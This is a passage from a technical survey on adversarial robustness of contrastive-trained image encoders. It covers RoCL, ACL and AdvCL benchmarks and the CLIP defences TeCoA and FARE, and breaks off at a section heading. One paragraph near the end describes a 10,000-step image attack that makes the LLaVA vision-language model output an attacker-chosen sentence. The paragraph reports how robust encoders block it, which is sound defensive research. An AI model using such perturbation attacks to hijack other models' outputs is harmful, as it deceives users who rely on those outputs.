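The simplex provides a wide margin in the representation space. For ten classes and representations of length one, two vertices are 1.49 apart, so a representation at one vertex has to move at least 0.75 before it is closer to another. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this guarantees that the predicted class cannot change if the encoder stretches changes near the image by a factor of less than about 1.5. Nothing in either loss keeps the factor that low. The center loss of Pang and colleagues fixed its targets in this arrangement before training, and AutoAttack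 still reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%.

Cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss have the same minimum, in which the classes form a simplex, but ResNet-18 networks that Graf and colleagues trained with the contrastive loss came closer to it and clustered each class more tightly. Their test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.7%, against 6.2–6.3% for two versions of cross-entropy. The contrastive loss also made random labels much harder to fit. As the share of random labels grew, training time rose roughly in proportion under cross-entropy but much faster under the contrastive loss, which could no longer fit all the CIFAR-10 labels once more than 80% were random. Graf and colleagues attribute this to the loss comparing images within each batch, so that a wrongly labelled image conflicts with every other image that has the same label.

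This is evidence of a useful implicit bias, but it concerns the labels of training images, not the neighbourhood of each image. Whether classes collapse exactly also depends on the set-up. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings under which the best arrangement keeps some spread within each class.

### Small gains on natural corruptions

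Khosla and colleagues tested robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, compression and other common kinds of damage applied at several strengths. The usual score is the mean corruption error, which scales a network's errors so that AlexNet, an early image network, scores 100.

| Network | Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 77.6% | 68.6 |
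| ResNet-50 | Supervised contrastive | 78.7% | 67.2 |
| ResNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 52.4 |
| ResNet-200 | Supervised contrastive | 81.4% | 50.6 |

The contrastive loss lowers the corruption error by less than two points in both comparisons, while the larger network and its training recipe lower it by about sixteen. A second measure, which adjusts for accuracy on undamaged photographs, also improves with the contrastive loss, from 96.2 to 94.6 for the smaller network and from 69.1 to 66.5 for the larger one. The paper reports no tests with adversarial attacks, so these results don't show whether the contrastive loss reduces the problem with adversarial examples that the paper attributes to cross-entropy.

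### What happens under attack

In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) compared the losses by training a ResNet-50 with each one for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). They used nearly identical augmentations and averaged the results of five runs. In the table, "self-supervised" means contrastive training without labels, as in SimCLR.

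| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The supervised contrastive network is more robust than the cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10 but less robust on CIFAR-100, where it did worse in five of the six attack settings. The self-supervised network is the least robust on both datasets. These results are for perturbations of at most one pixel level (1/255), an eighth of the usual limit. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0%.

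Self-supervised networks were also more fragile on video. A network trained with cross-entropy to recognise human actions had 59.4% clean accuracy, which fell to 12.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255. A contrastive network started higher, at 75.5%, but fell to 4.0% under the same attack.

Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives, the pairs of same-class images that a loss without labels pushes apart. Their argument has three steps:

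1. Pushing every image away from every other spreads single images evenly over the sphere, where the supervised loss spreads whole classes.
2. The classes then take up more room and lie closer to one another. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class for the self-supervised encoder, and 1.98 times for the supervised contrastive one.
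3. Images closer to a class boundary in the representation space need a smaller perturbation to cross it.

The dog example supports the first step, since scattering the dogs reduced InfoNCE from 4.62 to 0.29. To test the whole argument, Gupta and colleagues removed likely false negatives during training by dropping any negative whose cosine similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold. They lowered the threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 as the representations improved. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about halfway to the supervised contrastive network's 24.3%. This is stronger evidence than the distances alone because the experiment changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

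Published ImageNet networks fit the explanation less well. Under AutoAttack with a very small perturbation budget of 0.25/255, a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had 4.4% accuracy, compared with 16.2% for supervised training and 17.3% for BYOL, which uses no negative pairs. Among vision transformers, DINO, which also uses no negative pairs, beat supervised training in the same test. Under PGD at 1/255, however, DINO's accuracy fell to 14.1%, compared with 27.5% for the supervised network. These networks came from different groups with different training recipes, so the controlled CIFAR experiments deserve more weight.

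The third step is the weak point because distance in the representation space protects an image only if the encoder doesn't stretch small changes too much, and none of these losses measures that. False negatives can explain why self-supervised encoders are more fragile than supervised ones, but not why the supervised contrastive network, which has no false negatives if the labels are right, also lost nearly all its accuracy under changes of two pixel levels, keeping only 11.5%.

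### An average over random pairs

The more basic cause is that contrastive training makes its positive pairs by random augmentation and averages alignment over them, so a rare failure hardly affects the result. If the augmented copies of an image normally have a cosine of 0.9 with the original, and one copy in a million has a cosine of −1, the average falls by only about two millionths, but that one copy is enough for an attacker.

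Training would rarely include such a copy anyway. Khosla and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 for 350 epochs on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, or roughly 450 million positive pairs. Sutton and colleagues found that random noise seldom changes the predicted class, even when it is several times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Augmentations are not uniform noise, but they are also very unlikely to change an image in the directions an attacker would use.

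Most augmented copies are also far outside any usual perturbation budget. A random crop changes nearly every pixel value by a large amount. So the encoder learns to ignore certain large, structured changes but may remain sensitive to small changes of other kinds. When Gupta and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-C, a SimCLR network's accuracy dropped by a third more on average than a supervised network's. The SimCLR network showed little sensitivity only to changes in brightness and contrast, which its training had used as augmentations.

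Contrastive training may reward sensitivity to small patterns. To lower InfoNCE, the encoder has to distinguish one photograph from thousands of others, and any pattern that survives cropping and recolouring helps, however faint. This follows from the formula. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect in training with labels, where cross-entropy rewards fragile patterns that predict the class.

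A theorem in *The Loss Is Not Enough* by Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) points the same way. They suppose that each image comes from a vector of hidden factors on a sphere, which splits into a part $u$ that the augmentations never change and a part $v$ that they do. If augmentations could vary every factor and reach every point on the sphere, the best encoder would recover the factors with all their distances intact. But when $u$ stays fixed in every positive pair, an encoder of the form

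$$h(u,v)=\frac{(u,\,\lambda v)}{\|(u,\,\lambda v)\|},\qquad \lambda \text{ slightly below } 1,$$

has a lower loss than any encoder that preserves distances. Shrinking $v$ brings the two copies closer together, and the cost in uniformity is negligible at first. Because the result must have length one, shrinking $v$ also stretches $u$ wherever $v$ is the larger part. Near $u=0$, a change in $u$ grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$.

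In simulations with three hidden coordinates, a linear map from the learned representation explained essentially all the variation in the true factors when the augmentations varied all three. With one coordinate fixed, the share fell to between 5% and 25% for four of the five ways of generating the data. Zaliaduonis and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, and an attacker's pixel changes may not correspond to hidden factors. But if they resemble factors that augmentations leave unchanged, there is reason to think contrastive training would amplify them.

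### Noise that a network takes for a cat

Negative pairs have a similar limit. They consist of photographs, so training never pushes the representation of a cat away from that of a meaningless picture. Salvatore and colleagues measured how many such pictures a network accepts. For each class they did the following:

1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. Change the pixels step by step to raise the network's probability for the class, and stop when it exceeds 0.9.
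3. Repeat from many noise images and compute how many dimensions the results span.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If $v_j$ is the variance of the collected images along their $j$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}.$$

Equal variance in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image would give 3,072, and variance in a single direction would give 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$.

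| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 |
| Confident images, ordinary classifier | about 3,060 |
| Confident images, CLIP | about 2,650 |
| Confident images, most robust classifiers | about 250 |

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained with a contrastive loss to match photographs with their captions. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used captions such as "a photo of a cat" and collected images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's embedding. Natural photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with such short captions, yet the collected images looked like noise to people. On full-size images, the set for each caption spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a caption of random letters gave about the same result as a real one.

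Even after contrastive training on a very large collection, the sets of images that CLIP scored confidently had hundreds of times as many dimensions as sets of natural images. CLIP's figure on small images was lower than the ordinary classifier's, but this does not show that the contrastive loss helped, because the models also differ in architecture and training data, and the cut-off for CLIP is a cosine instead of a probability. CLIP's positive pairs also join images with text, not with augmented copies.

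The numbers also depend on the search, which starts from noise and stops at the threshold. When the threshold is nearby, the final image keeps most of the original noise, which varies in every direction. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore partly measure how little the search has to change a random image to get a confident answer. This distance also matters for attacks, and Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from noise reliably predicts the distance from natural images.

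Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions. The number fell to about 250 in networks trained on perturbed images, though none of these was trained specifically to reduce it. The correlation can't show whether having fewer dimensions causes the robustness.

### Robustness from geometry alone

*Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) revives the argument that a well-ordered representation space is enough to resist attacks without adversarial training. The method assigns each class its own block of coordinates in the representation. For a ResNet-18 with 512 coordinates and 100 classes, each class gets five coordinates, and twelve are left over. The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the average squared value of the 507 coordinates outside the image's own block. The penalty doesn't require pairs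 of images, so it adds almost no computation.

The paper proves that the predicted class cannot change if the *representation* moves by less than a certain margin. This robustness certificate does not extend to the input image, because nothing bounds how much the encoder amplifies a change in pixels. The first deep version of differential training had failed for the same reason.

CCAR does help with wrong labels. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were random, a linear classifier on the CCAR representation reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% after cross-entropy alone and 72.3% after cross-entropy plus a contrastive loss.

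Samanta and colleagues compared CCAR with cross-entropy on three kinds of perturbed images, using networks trained with 40% random labels on a 100-class part of ImageNet. CCAR did better under Gaussian noise and under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and about as well under PGD with 20 steps. Samanta and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack or an attack designed for the new penalty. They conclude that the geometry does not resist an attack that takes many steps, so only the one-step result supports the claim of adversarial robustness.

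## Contrastive training on worst-case pairs

Random augmentations almost never produce the copy of a photograph that an attacker would choose. Contrastive training can include that copy by using projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for it. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, but it works on any loss that has a gradient with respect to the pixels, including contrastive losses. The result approximates a worst-case pair, which consists of an image and the perturbed copy, within the perturbation budget, whose encoding differs most from the original's.

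The training problem then has the same form as adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(t(x)+\delta,\;t'(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$ are two random augmentations of the image $x$, and $\ell$ is InfoNCE, the loss for picking an image's other augmentation out of a batch.

The search can greatly increase the training loss. In the earlier example with a thousand negatives, a copy at cosine 0.9 has a loss of 0.29. If PGD found a copy at cosine −1 for every image, the average loss would be 17.9.

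### A training step without labels

RoCL, short for robust contrastive learning, was an early method of this kind. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe a training step that needs no labels:

1. Take a batch of images and make two random augmentations of each, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$.
2. Run PGD on $t(x)$ with a budget of 8/255 to raise the contrastive loss, using $t'(x)$ as the positive and the other images as negatives. This gives the perturbed copy.
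3. Compute the contrastive loss for $t(x)$ with two positives, $t'(x)$ and the perturbed copy.
4. Add $\lambda$ times a second contrastive loss, in which the perturbed copy is the anchor and $t'(x)$ is its positive.
5. Update the encoder and the projection network to lower the total.

Step 2 searches for a change that makes the encoder confuse one photograph with another, regardless of their classes. After the encoder is trained, it is frozen, and a linear classifier is trained on its outputs for clean labelled images, as with SimCLR.

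On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SimCLR classified 91.25% of clean images correctly, but only 0.63% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. RoCL's accuracy was 83.71% on clean images and 40.27% under the attack, not far from the 81.63% and 44.50% of adversarial training with labels. RoCL also did better than adversarial training under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 (63.82% against 59.26%), a type of attack neither method had trained on.

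Kim and colleagues also varied what the search in step 2 maximises. Maximising the squared distance between the two outputs gave 40.12% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the contrastive loss, so the negatives seem to contribute little to the search. Minimising the cosine gave only 9.30%. This gap is puzzling because, for vectors of length one, the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine, so the two searches would take identical steps. The gap must come from the lengths of the vectors or some detail of the implementation.

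(Perturbed images can also serve ordinary contrastive learning. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, used them to make the negative pairs more challenging.)

### Perturbing one copy or both

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares three versions of adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), which differ in where they place the perturbation. The first perturbs one of the two augmented copies. The second perturbs both, searching for the two perturbations jointly. The third, called dual stream, adds the loss on two perturbed copies to the ordinary SimCLR loss on the unperturbed pair, with equal weight.

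They used the resulting encoder as a starting point and then trained the whole network on labelled CIFAR-10 images with the TRADES loss.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no perturbation | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Both copies perturbed | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| One copy perturbed | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

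In the SimCLR control, contrastive pre-training on random pairs adds 0.6 points of robust accuracy. The worst-case search adds almost three more. A network without pre-training already reaches 49.36%, so most of the robustness in every row comes from the later training with labels.

These gains depend on normalising clean and perturbed images separately. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale intermediate values according to their typical mean and spread. These statistics differ between clean and perturbed images, so Jiang and colleagues kept a separate set of normalisation parameters for each kind of image and shared everything else. With a single set, accuracy under PGD after dual-stream pre-training was 40.10%, well below the result with no pre-training.

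The choice of normalisation set also matters when the encoder is frozen. With a linear classifier trained on clean images, the clean set gave 91.02% accuracy on clean images and 0.20% under PGD, while the perturbed set gave 79.76% and 30.31%. The two encoders differed only in their normalisation.

### Losing robustness when a classifier is added

A classifier built on an encoder trained with worst-case pairs can withstand attacks that raise the contrastive loss but fail under attacks that raise cross-entropy. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained a ResNet-50 encoder on such pairs, froze it, and added a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 70.13% on clean images, 65.88% when PGD at 8/255 raised the contrastive loss, and 11.91% when PGD attacked the encoder and classifier together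 by raising cross-entropy.

The projection network between the encoder and the contrastive loss may be part of the reason. Suppose an image's representation is $(a,b)=(2,1)$, the projection network uses only $a$, and a later classifier computes the gap between two classes as $a+3b$. The gap is 5. An attack on the contrastive loss can raise the loss only by changing $a$, and if it lowers $a$ to 1, the gap is still 4. An attack on the classifier can lower $b$ to −1, which makes the gap −1 and flips the label. Training on the contrastive loss would not have penalised the change in $b$.

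Some direct evidence for this comes from Bui, Le and colleagues (2021). In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, they found that a two-layer projection network gave lower AutoAttack accuracy than a single linear layer (39.7% against 41.3%). A second version of their method showed the same pattern (41.1% against 42.3%). On 1,000 test images, the differences are only 16 and 12 images.

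Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, emphasize the mismatch between the tasks. Contrastive training without labels separates individual photographs, so it does not keep images of one class away from a boundary that the classifier will draw later. Training the linear layer on perturbed images recovers some of the lost robustness. In their tests, this raised RoCL's accuracy under PGD from 39.54% to 43.11%, and Kim and colleagues reported a rise from 40.27% to 47.69%. Retraining the whole network on clean images with cross-entropy erases the robustness.

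### High-frequency views and pseudo-labels

The method that Fan and colleagues propose, AdvCL, changes the pre-training in three ways so that a plain linear classifier will do.

It perturbs the whole original image instead of a random crop, since an attacker at test time also works on whole images. It also adds a view that contains only the image's fine detail. To make this view, it uses a Fourier transform to separate slow and rapid variations in brightness and colour, and keeps only the rapid ones. Earlier work had suggested that rapid variations help networks generalise and that attackers concentrate on them. The contrastive loss pulls together four versions of each photograph: two random augmentations, the perturbed image and the fine-detail image.

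The third change supplies pseudo-labels as a substitute for class labels. A pretrained network turns every image into a vector, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups, and each image's group number becomes its pseudo-label. AdvCL then adds ordinary adversarial training, with cross-entropy, on the pseudo-labels. It uses clusterings into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups at once and averages the losses.

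The first change improved accuracy under PGD the most. Perturbing the whole image gave 50.19%, compared with 43.51% for perturbing two crops and keeping their clean versions. Adding the fine-detail view raised accuracy to 50.45%. Removing pseudo-labels from the full method lowered accuracy under PGD to 48.89% and clean accuracy by three points. The best pseudo-labels came from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did not use, but pseudo-labels from CIFAR-10 alone did nearly as well, at 50.10%.

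The next table gives Fan and colleagues' ResNet-18 results for all these methods. All attacks use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. "Linear" means training a linear classifier on clean images over a frozen encoder, and "full" means adversarially training the whole network with labels, starting from the encoder.

| Fine-tuning | Encoder training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
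|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adversarial training with labels | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% | 50.53% | 19.53% |
| Linear | RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% | 49.53% | 8.66% |
| Linear | ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 47.51% | 16.33% |
| Linear | AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 48.34% | 19.78% |
| Full | Adversarial training with labels | 79.86% | 49.89% | 46.19% | 52.22% | 21.61% |
| Full | RoCL | 81.01% | 51.35% | 47.88% | 55.10% | 22.38% |
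| Full | ACL | 82.19% | 52.82% | 49.27% | 56.61% | 23.63% |
| Full | AdvCL | 83.62% | 52.77% | 49.77% | 56.77% | 24.72% |

With a linear classifier, AdvCL is six points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD but only 0.35 points more accurate under AutoAttack. RoCL's accuracy is eleven points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The cause is probably the same one that inflated earlier results, an attack loss that gives PGD poor directions. Too few PGD steps can't explain the gap, because Kim and colleagues ran 100 steps against RoCL and its accuracy only fell from 40.27% to 39.74%. So training on worst-case pairs without labels can about match adversarial training with labels, but only with the help of pseudo-labels, and PGD accuracy alone overstates its robustness.

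With full fine-tuning, all three methods beat the baseline on both datasets and under both attacks, but the size of the lead depends on which baseline score is used. A ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training scored 46.19% in this comparison, 46.33% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, and 48.81% in those of Bui and colleagues, who used a more carefully tuned training recipe. AdvCL's lead is 3.6 points over the first score and one point over the last.

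The advantage is less consistent when the encoder is fine-tuned on a different dataset. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and fully fine-tuned on STL-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 33.10% with supervised pre-training, 34.70% with AdvCL, 32.50% with ACL and 29.40% with RoCL.

Pre-training helps most clearly when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels (500 images), used it to label the remaining images, and then ran adversarial training on the full set. Starting from ACL gave 75.66% clean accuracy and 50.67% under PGD, compared with 41.88% and 30.46% without pre-training. The first network's labels were 86.73% correct with ACL and 37.67% without it. Better labels probably explain most of the gain. Ordinary SimCLR might produce labels about as good, but it was not part of this comparison.

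### Adding the term to training with labels

If labels are available, one can add a contrastive term directly to adversarial training and measure its effect by running the same training without it.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, used the triplet loss, as *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) had a few months earlier. Their anchor is a perturbed image, the positive is a random clean image of the same class, and the negative is the clean image of another class that is closest to the anchor in the batch. The total loss adds this term to cross-entropy on the perturbed image, along with a small penalty on the length of the representations. To save compute, they use PGD to maximize only cross-entropy, so the anchor isn't the worst case for the triplet loss.

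Bui and colleagues used the supervised contrastive loss but replaced random augmentations with the perturbed copies. The loss pulls each image towards its own perturbed copy and towards clean and perturbed images of its class. One variant keeps a positive only if the network predicts the same class for it as for the anchor, and a negative only if the network confuses it with the anchor. By the end of training, this leaves about 11 of 26 positives and 14 of 229 negatives. The full method also adds a KL penalty between clean and perturbed predictions, much like the one in TRADES.

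Hotegni and Peitz's MOREL adds two terms to an existing robust training loss. The first rewards high cosine similarity between the representations of an image and its perturbed copy. The second is a supervised contrastive loss, applied after an extra module that mixes information between images of the same class. The classifier does not use this module at test time.

The table compares networks with and without the triplet or contrastive term on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

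| Network and set-up | Attack | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Wide ResNet, closest negatives | PGD, 20 starts | 45.21% | 50.03% |
| Mao and colleagues, Wide ResNet, random negatives | PGD, 20 starts | 45.21% | 45.55% |
| Bui and colleagues, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.81% | 50.31% |
| Bui and colleagues, Wide ResNet | AutoAttack | 51.12% | 52.80% |
| Bui and colleagues, ResNet-20 | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | 36.1% | 34.7% |
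| Bui and colleagues, ResNet-20 with KL penalty | AutoAttack, 1,000 images | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| Hotegni and Peitz, ResNet-18 | PGD, 100 steps | 48.85% | 49.01% |

The triplet loss gives the largest gain, nearly five points, nearly all of which depends on choosing hard negatives. With random negatives, the gain almost vanishes and clean accuracy falls from 87.14% to 81.02%. On Tiny ImageNet, hard negatives gave a gain of 1.2 points, and clean accuracy fell by almost four points. The experiments predate AutoAttack. Twenty PGD starts are a fairly strong test, but they all use the same attack loss.

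The ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet rows are better evidence because the attack is stronger and clean accuracy also rose, by 2.3 and 2.8 points. These results are confounded, though, because cross-entropy in those runs covered only the perturbed copies, so adding the contrastive term also added clean images to training. The KL penalty also uses clean images, and when it is already included, the contrastive term adds only 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.7 on the Wide ResNet.

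In the runs with the smaller ResNet-20, cross-entropy was already applied to both clean and perturbed images. Adding the contrastive term alone lowered AutoAttack accuracy at every weight that Bui and colleagues tried, while the KL penalty raised it from 36.1% to between 38.2% and 43.1%, with growing losses in clean accuracy. The variant that ignores most of the batch reached 42.0% when combined with the penalty, two points above the penalty alone. The penalty can therefore account for 3.9 of the 5.9 points that the full method gained over adversarial training on this network.

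MOREL's contrastive term adds 0.16 points. A small gain is expected because the term's weight inside the robustness loss is 0.00001 and, with eight images per batch and ten classes, each image has on average less than one other image of its class to compare with. The cosine term and the other changes to training add a further 0.3 points over the baseline under the same attack. The figures that the paper labels AutoAttack can't confirm these gains. They are about 70% for networks that score about 50% under PGD, and a standard AutoAttack run includes PGD, so its result could not be twenty points higher.

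### Clean and perturbed representations, layer by layer

Adversarial training brings the representations of an image and its perturbed copy together even without a similarity term, although this is the usual reason for adding one. Ghofrani and colleagues trained networks with a contrastive loss, a supervised contrastive loss and plain cross-entropy, each with and without worst-case perturbations. They then compared each network's representations of clean images and perturbed copies at every layer, using centred kernel alignment. This measure is high when both sets of representations have the same images close together and the same images far apart, even if one set is rotated or enlarged relative to the other.

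Under all three losses, clean and perturbed images had very different representations after ordinary training, especially in the later layers, but similar ones after adversarial training. Cross-entropy on perturbed images was enough to make the representations similar, although it has no term comparing an image with its perturbed copy. If both must get the same label with high confidence, and the last layer is linear, their final representations must be similar at least in the directions that determine the class.

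Unlike the other networks, the contrastive network's clean and perturbed representations still drifted apart in the middle layers after training on worst-case pairs. Adversarially training the whole network with labels reduced this drift and made the network more robust. Larger budgets during training also made the representations more similar, mainly in the last layers.

This similarity is measured over a whole set of images, so the network can still misclassify many of them. PGD at 8/255 cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained cross-entropy network from 76.33% to 32.52%, even though its clean and perturbed representations were similar overall. Bui and colleagues used a measure more closely tied to classification, the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between classes, with perturbed copies included. This ratio was 0.64 after adversarial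 training and 0.49 with their full method. They also noticed that adversarial training shrinks both distances, which brings different classes closer together. A contrastive term counteracts that, which may be why it improved clean accuracy on the larger networks.

### Contrastive term or worst-case search

Changing how the pairs are chosen affects robustness far more than changing the loss. Bui and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the supervised contrastive loss on random augmentations. Adversarial training with cross-entropy alone gave 48.81%, and adding the contrastive loss raised this to 50.31%. RoCL trains its encoder without cross-entropy and still reaches 28.38% under AutoAttack with a linear classifier, while SimCLR's accuracy is close to zero even under PGD. Hu and colleagues' squared-error experiments fit the same pattern. Several quite different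 losses work when PGD generates the training images, but none has worked at this budget without it.

The contrastive term is still worth using for a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack together with better clean accuracy, and the results with 500 labels suggest that it helps more when labels are scarce. But the strongest networks have achieved their results without it. The TRADES network of Bartoldson and colleagues is more than twenty points above any of these contrastive results on CIFAR-10.

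*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive training on worst-case pairs to dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. The loss pulls each synthetic image towards its perturbed copy and other images of its class, and pushes it away from the most similar images of other classes. The method also sorts the perturbed images by robust margin, the smallest gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit that PGD can find within the perturbation budget, and trains on the smallest margins first. Across several datasets and six attacks, it beat earlier robust distillation methods by 2.8% on average.

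They argue for the sorting on the grounds that an average over all images hides the few that an attacker can break. Random augmentations have the same weakness among the copies of a single image. But robust accuracy is the share of images with margins above zero, so the smallest margin alone does not determine it. If three images have margins of −5, −0.1 and 2, raising the first to −4 improves the minimum but leaves robust accuracy at one in three, while raising the second to 0.1 increases it to two in three. Training on the smallest margins first can therefore use training steps on images that the network will get wrong anyway.

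## Holding a pre-trained model to its own response on the unaltered input

TRADES and logit pairing compare two outputs of the network in training, so both sides of each pair move as its parameters change. A model that already handles clean inputs well offers a fixed target instead. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of its encoder, $\phi_0$, and trains a second copy, $\phi$, to put every perturbed image where the frozen one puts the original:

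$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|^2\Big].$$

The frozen encoder computes the target, so nobody has to label the images. Negative pairs are unnecessary too, because collapse no longer gives a low loss. If $\phi$ gave every image the same vector $c$, the loss would be the average squared distance from $c$ to the original representations. The best $c$ is their mean, and the loss then equals their variance. Shrinking the outputs doesn't lower the loss either. In the logit-pairing example, lowering the clean logits from (10, 0) to the copy's (3, 0) removed the whole penalty, but with (10, 0) as a frozen target, the same change leaves the penalty at 49.

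The same loss also keeps the clean image's representation close to the target, since the allowed perturbations include zero. Let $d$ be the largest distance from the target over all allowed perturbations. The new representations of the clean image and every perturbed copy then lie within $d$ of the target, so no allowed perturbation moves the representation by more than $2d$. However, $\phi$ also reproduces the original model's mistakes on clean images.

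### Two ways to make CLIP robust

Much of this work concerns CLIP, which has almost no robustness as released. To classify an image, CLIP encodes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Changing the sentences gives a new classifier without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

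In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, a form of adversarial training that uses the text vectors of the ImageNet class names as the last layer. PGD perturbs an image, and cross-entropy on the cosine similarities moves the perturbed image's vector towards the text vector for its label and away from the other text vectors. This raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

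*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) objects that TeCoA's loss constrains image vectors too little, because it involves only the ImageNet classes and the cosine ignores a vector's length. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 1, 2), and the training texts for "cat" and "dog" point along the first two axes. Fine-tuning could change the vector to (6, 2, −4) without changing either cosine, so TeCoA's loss would stay the same. But the image's cosine with a text along the third axis would change sign, and any program that reads the vector directly would receive one twice as long. The squared distance between the two vectors is 46, so a loss based on that distance would penalize the change.

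Their method, FARE, minimises the frozen-copy loss above. It uses ten PGD steps to search for the perturbation that moves the image's vector furthest from its original position. Training makes two passes through the ImageNet photographs, without labels, and uses about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table compares the two methods on a large CLIP encoder, using the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack. Neither method used the 13 other collections for training.

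| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

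TeCoA is clearly more robust on ImageNet, where it had labels. On the other collections, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy and has mostly similar robust accuracy, except that the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 falls behind TeCoA when the attack budget is doubled. The frozen target therefore mainly preserves what CLIP could already do.

FARE's loss keeps the encoder close to its original outputs only on images that resemble the ImageNet photographs used in training. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE and 26.1% with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255.

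A frozen target is also convenient when other software depends on the encoder. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, receives them through CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in the new encoders without retraining the rest of LLaVA. They then used a 10,000-step attack with a budget of 4/255 to try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255. On clean images, LLaVA's average score over four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

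### Matching representations or predictions

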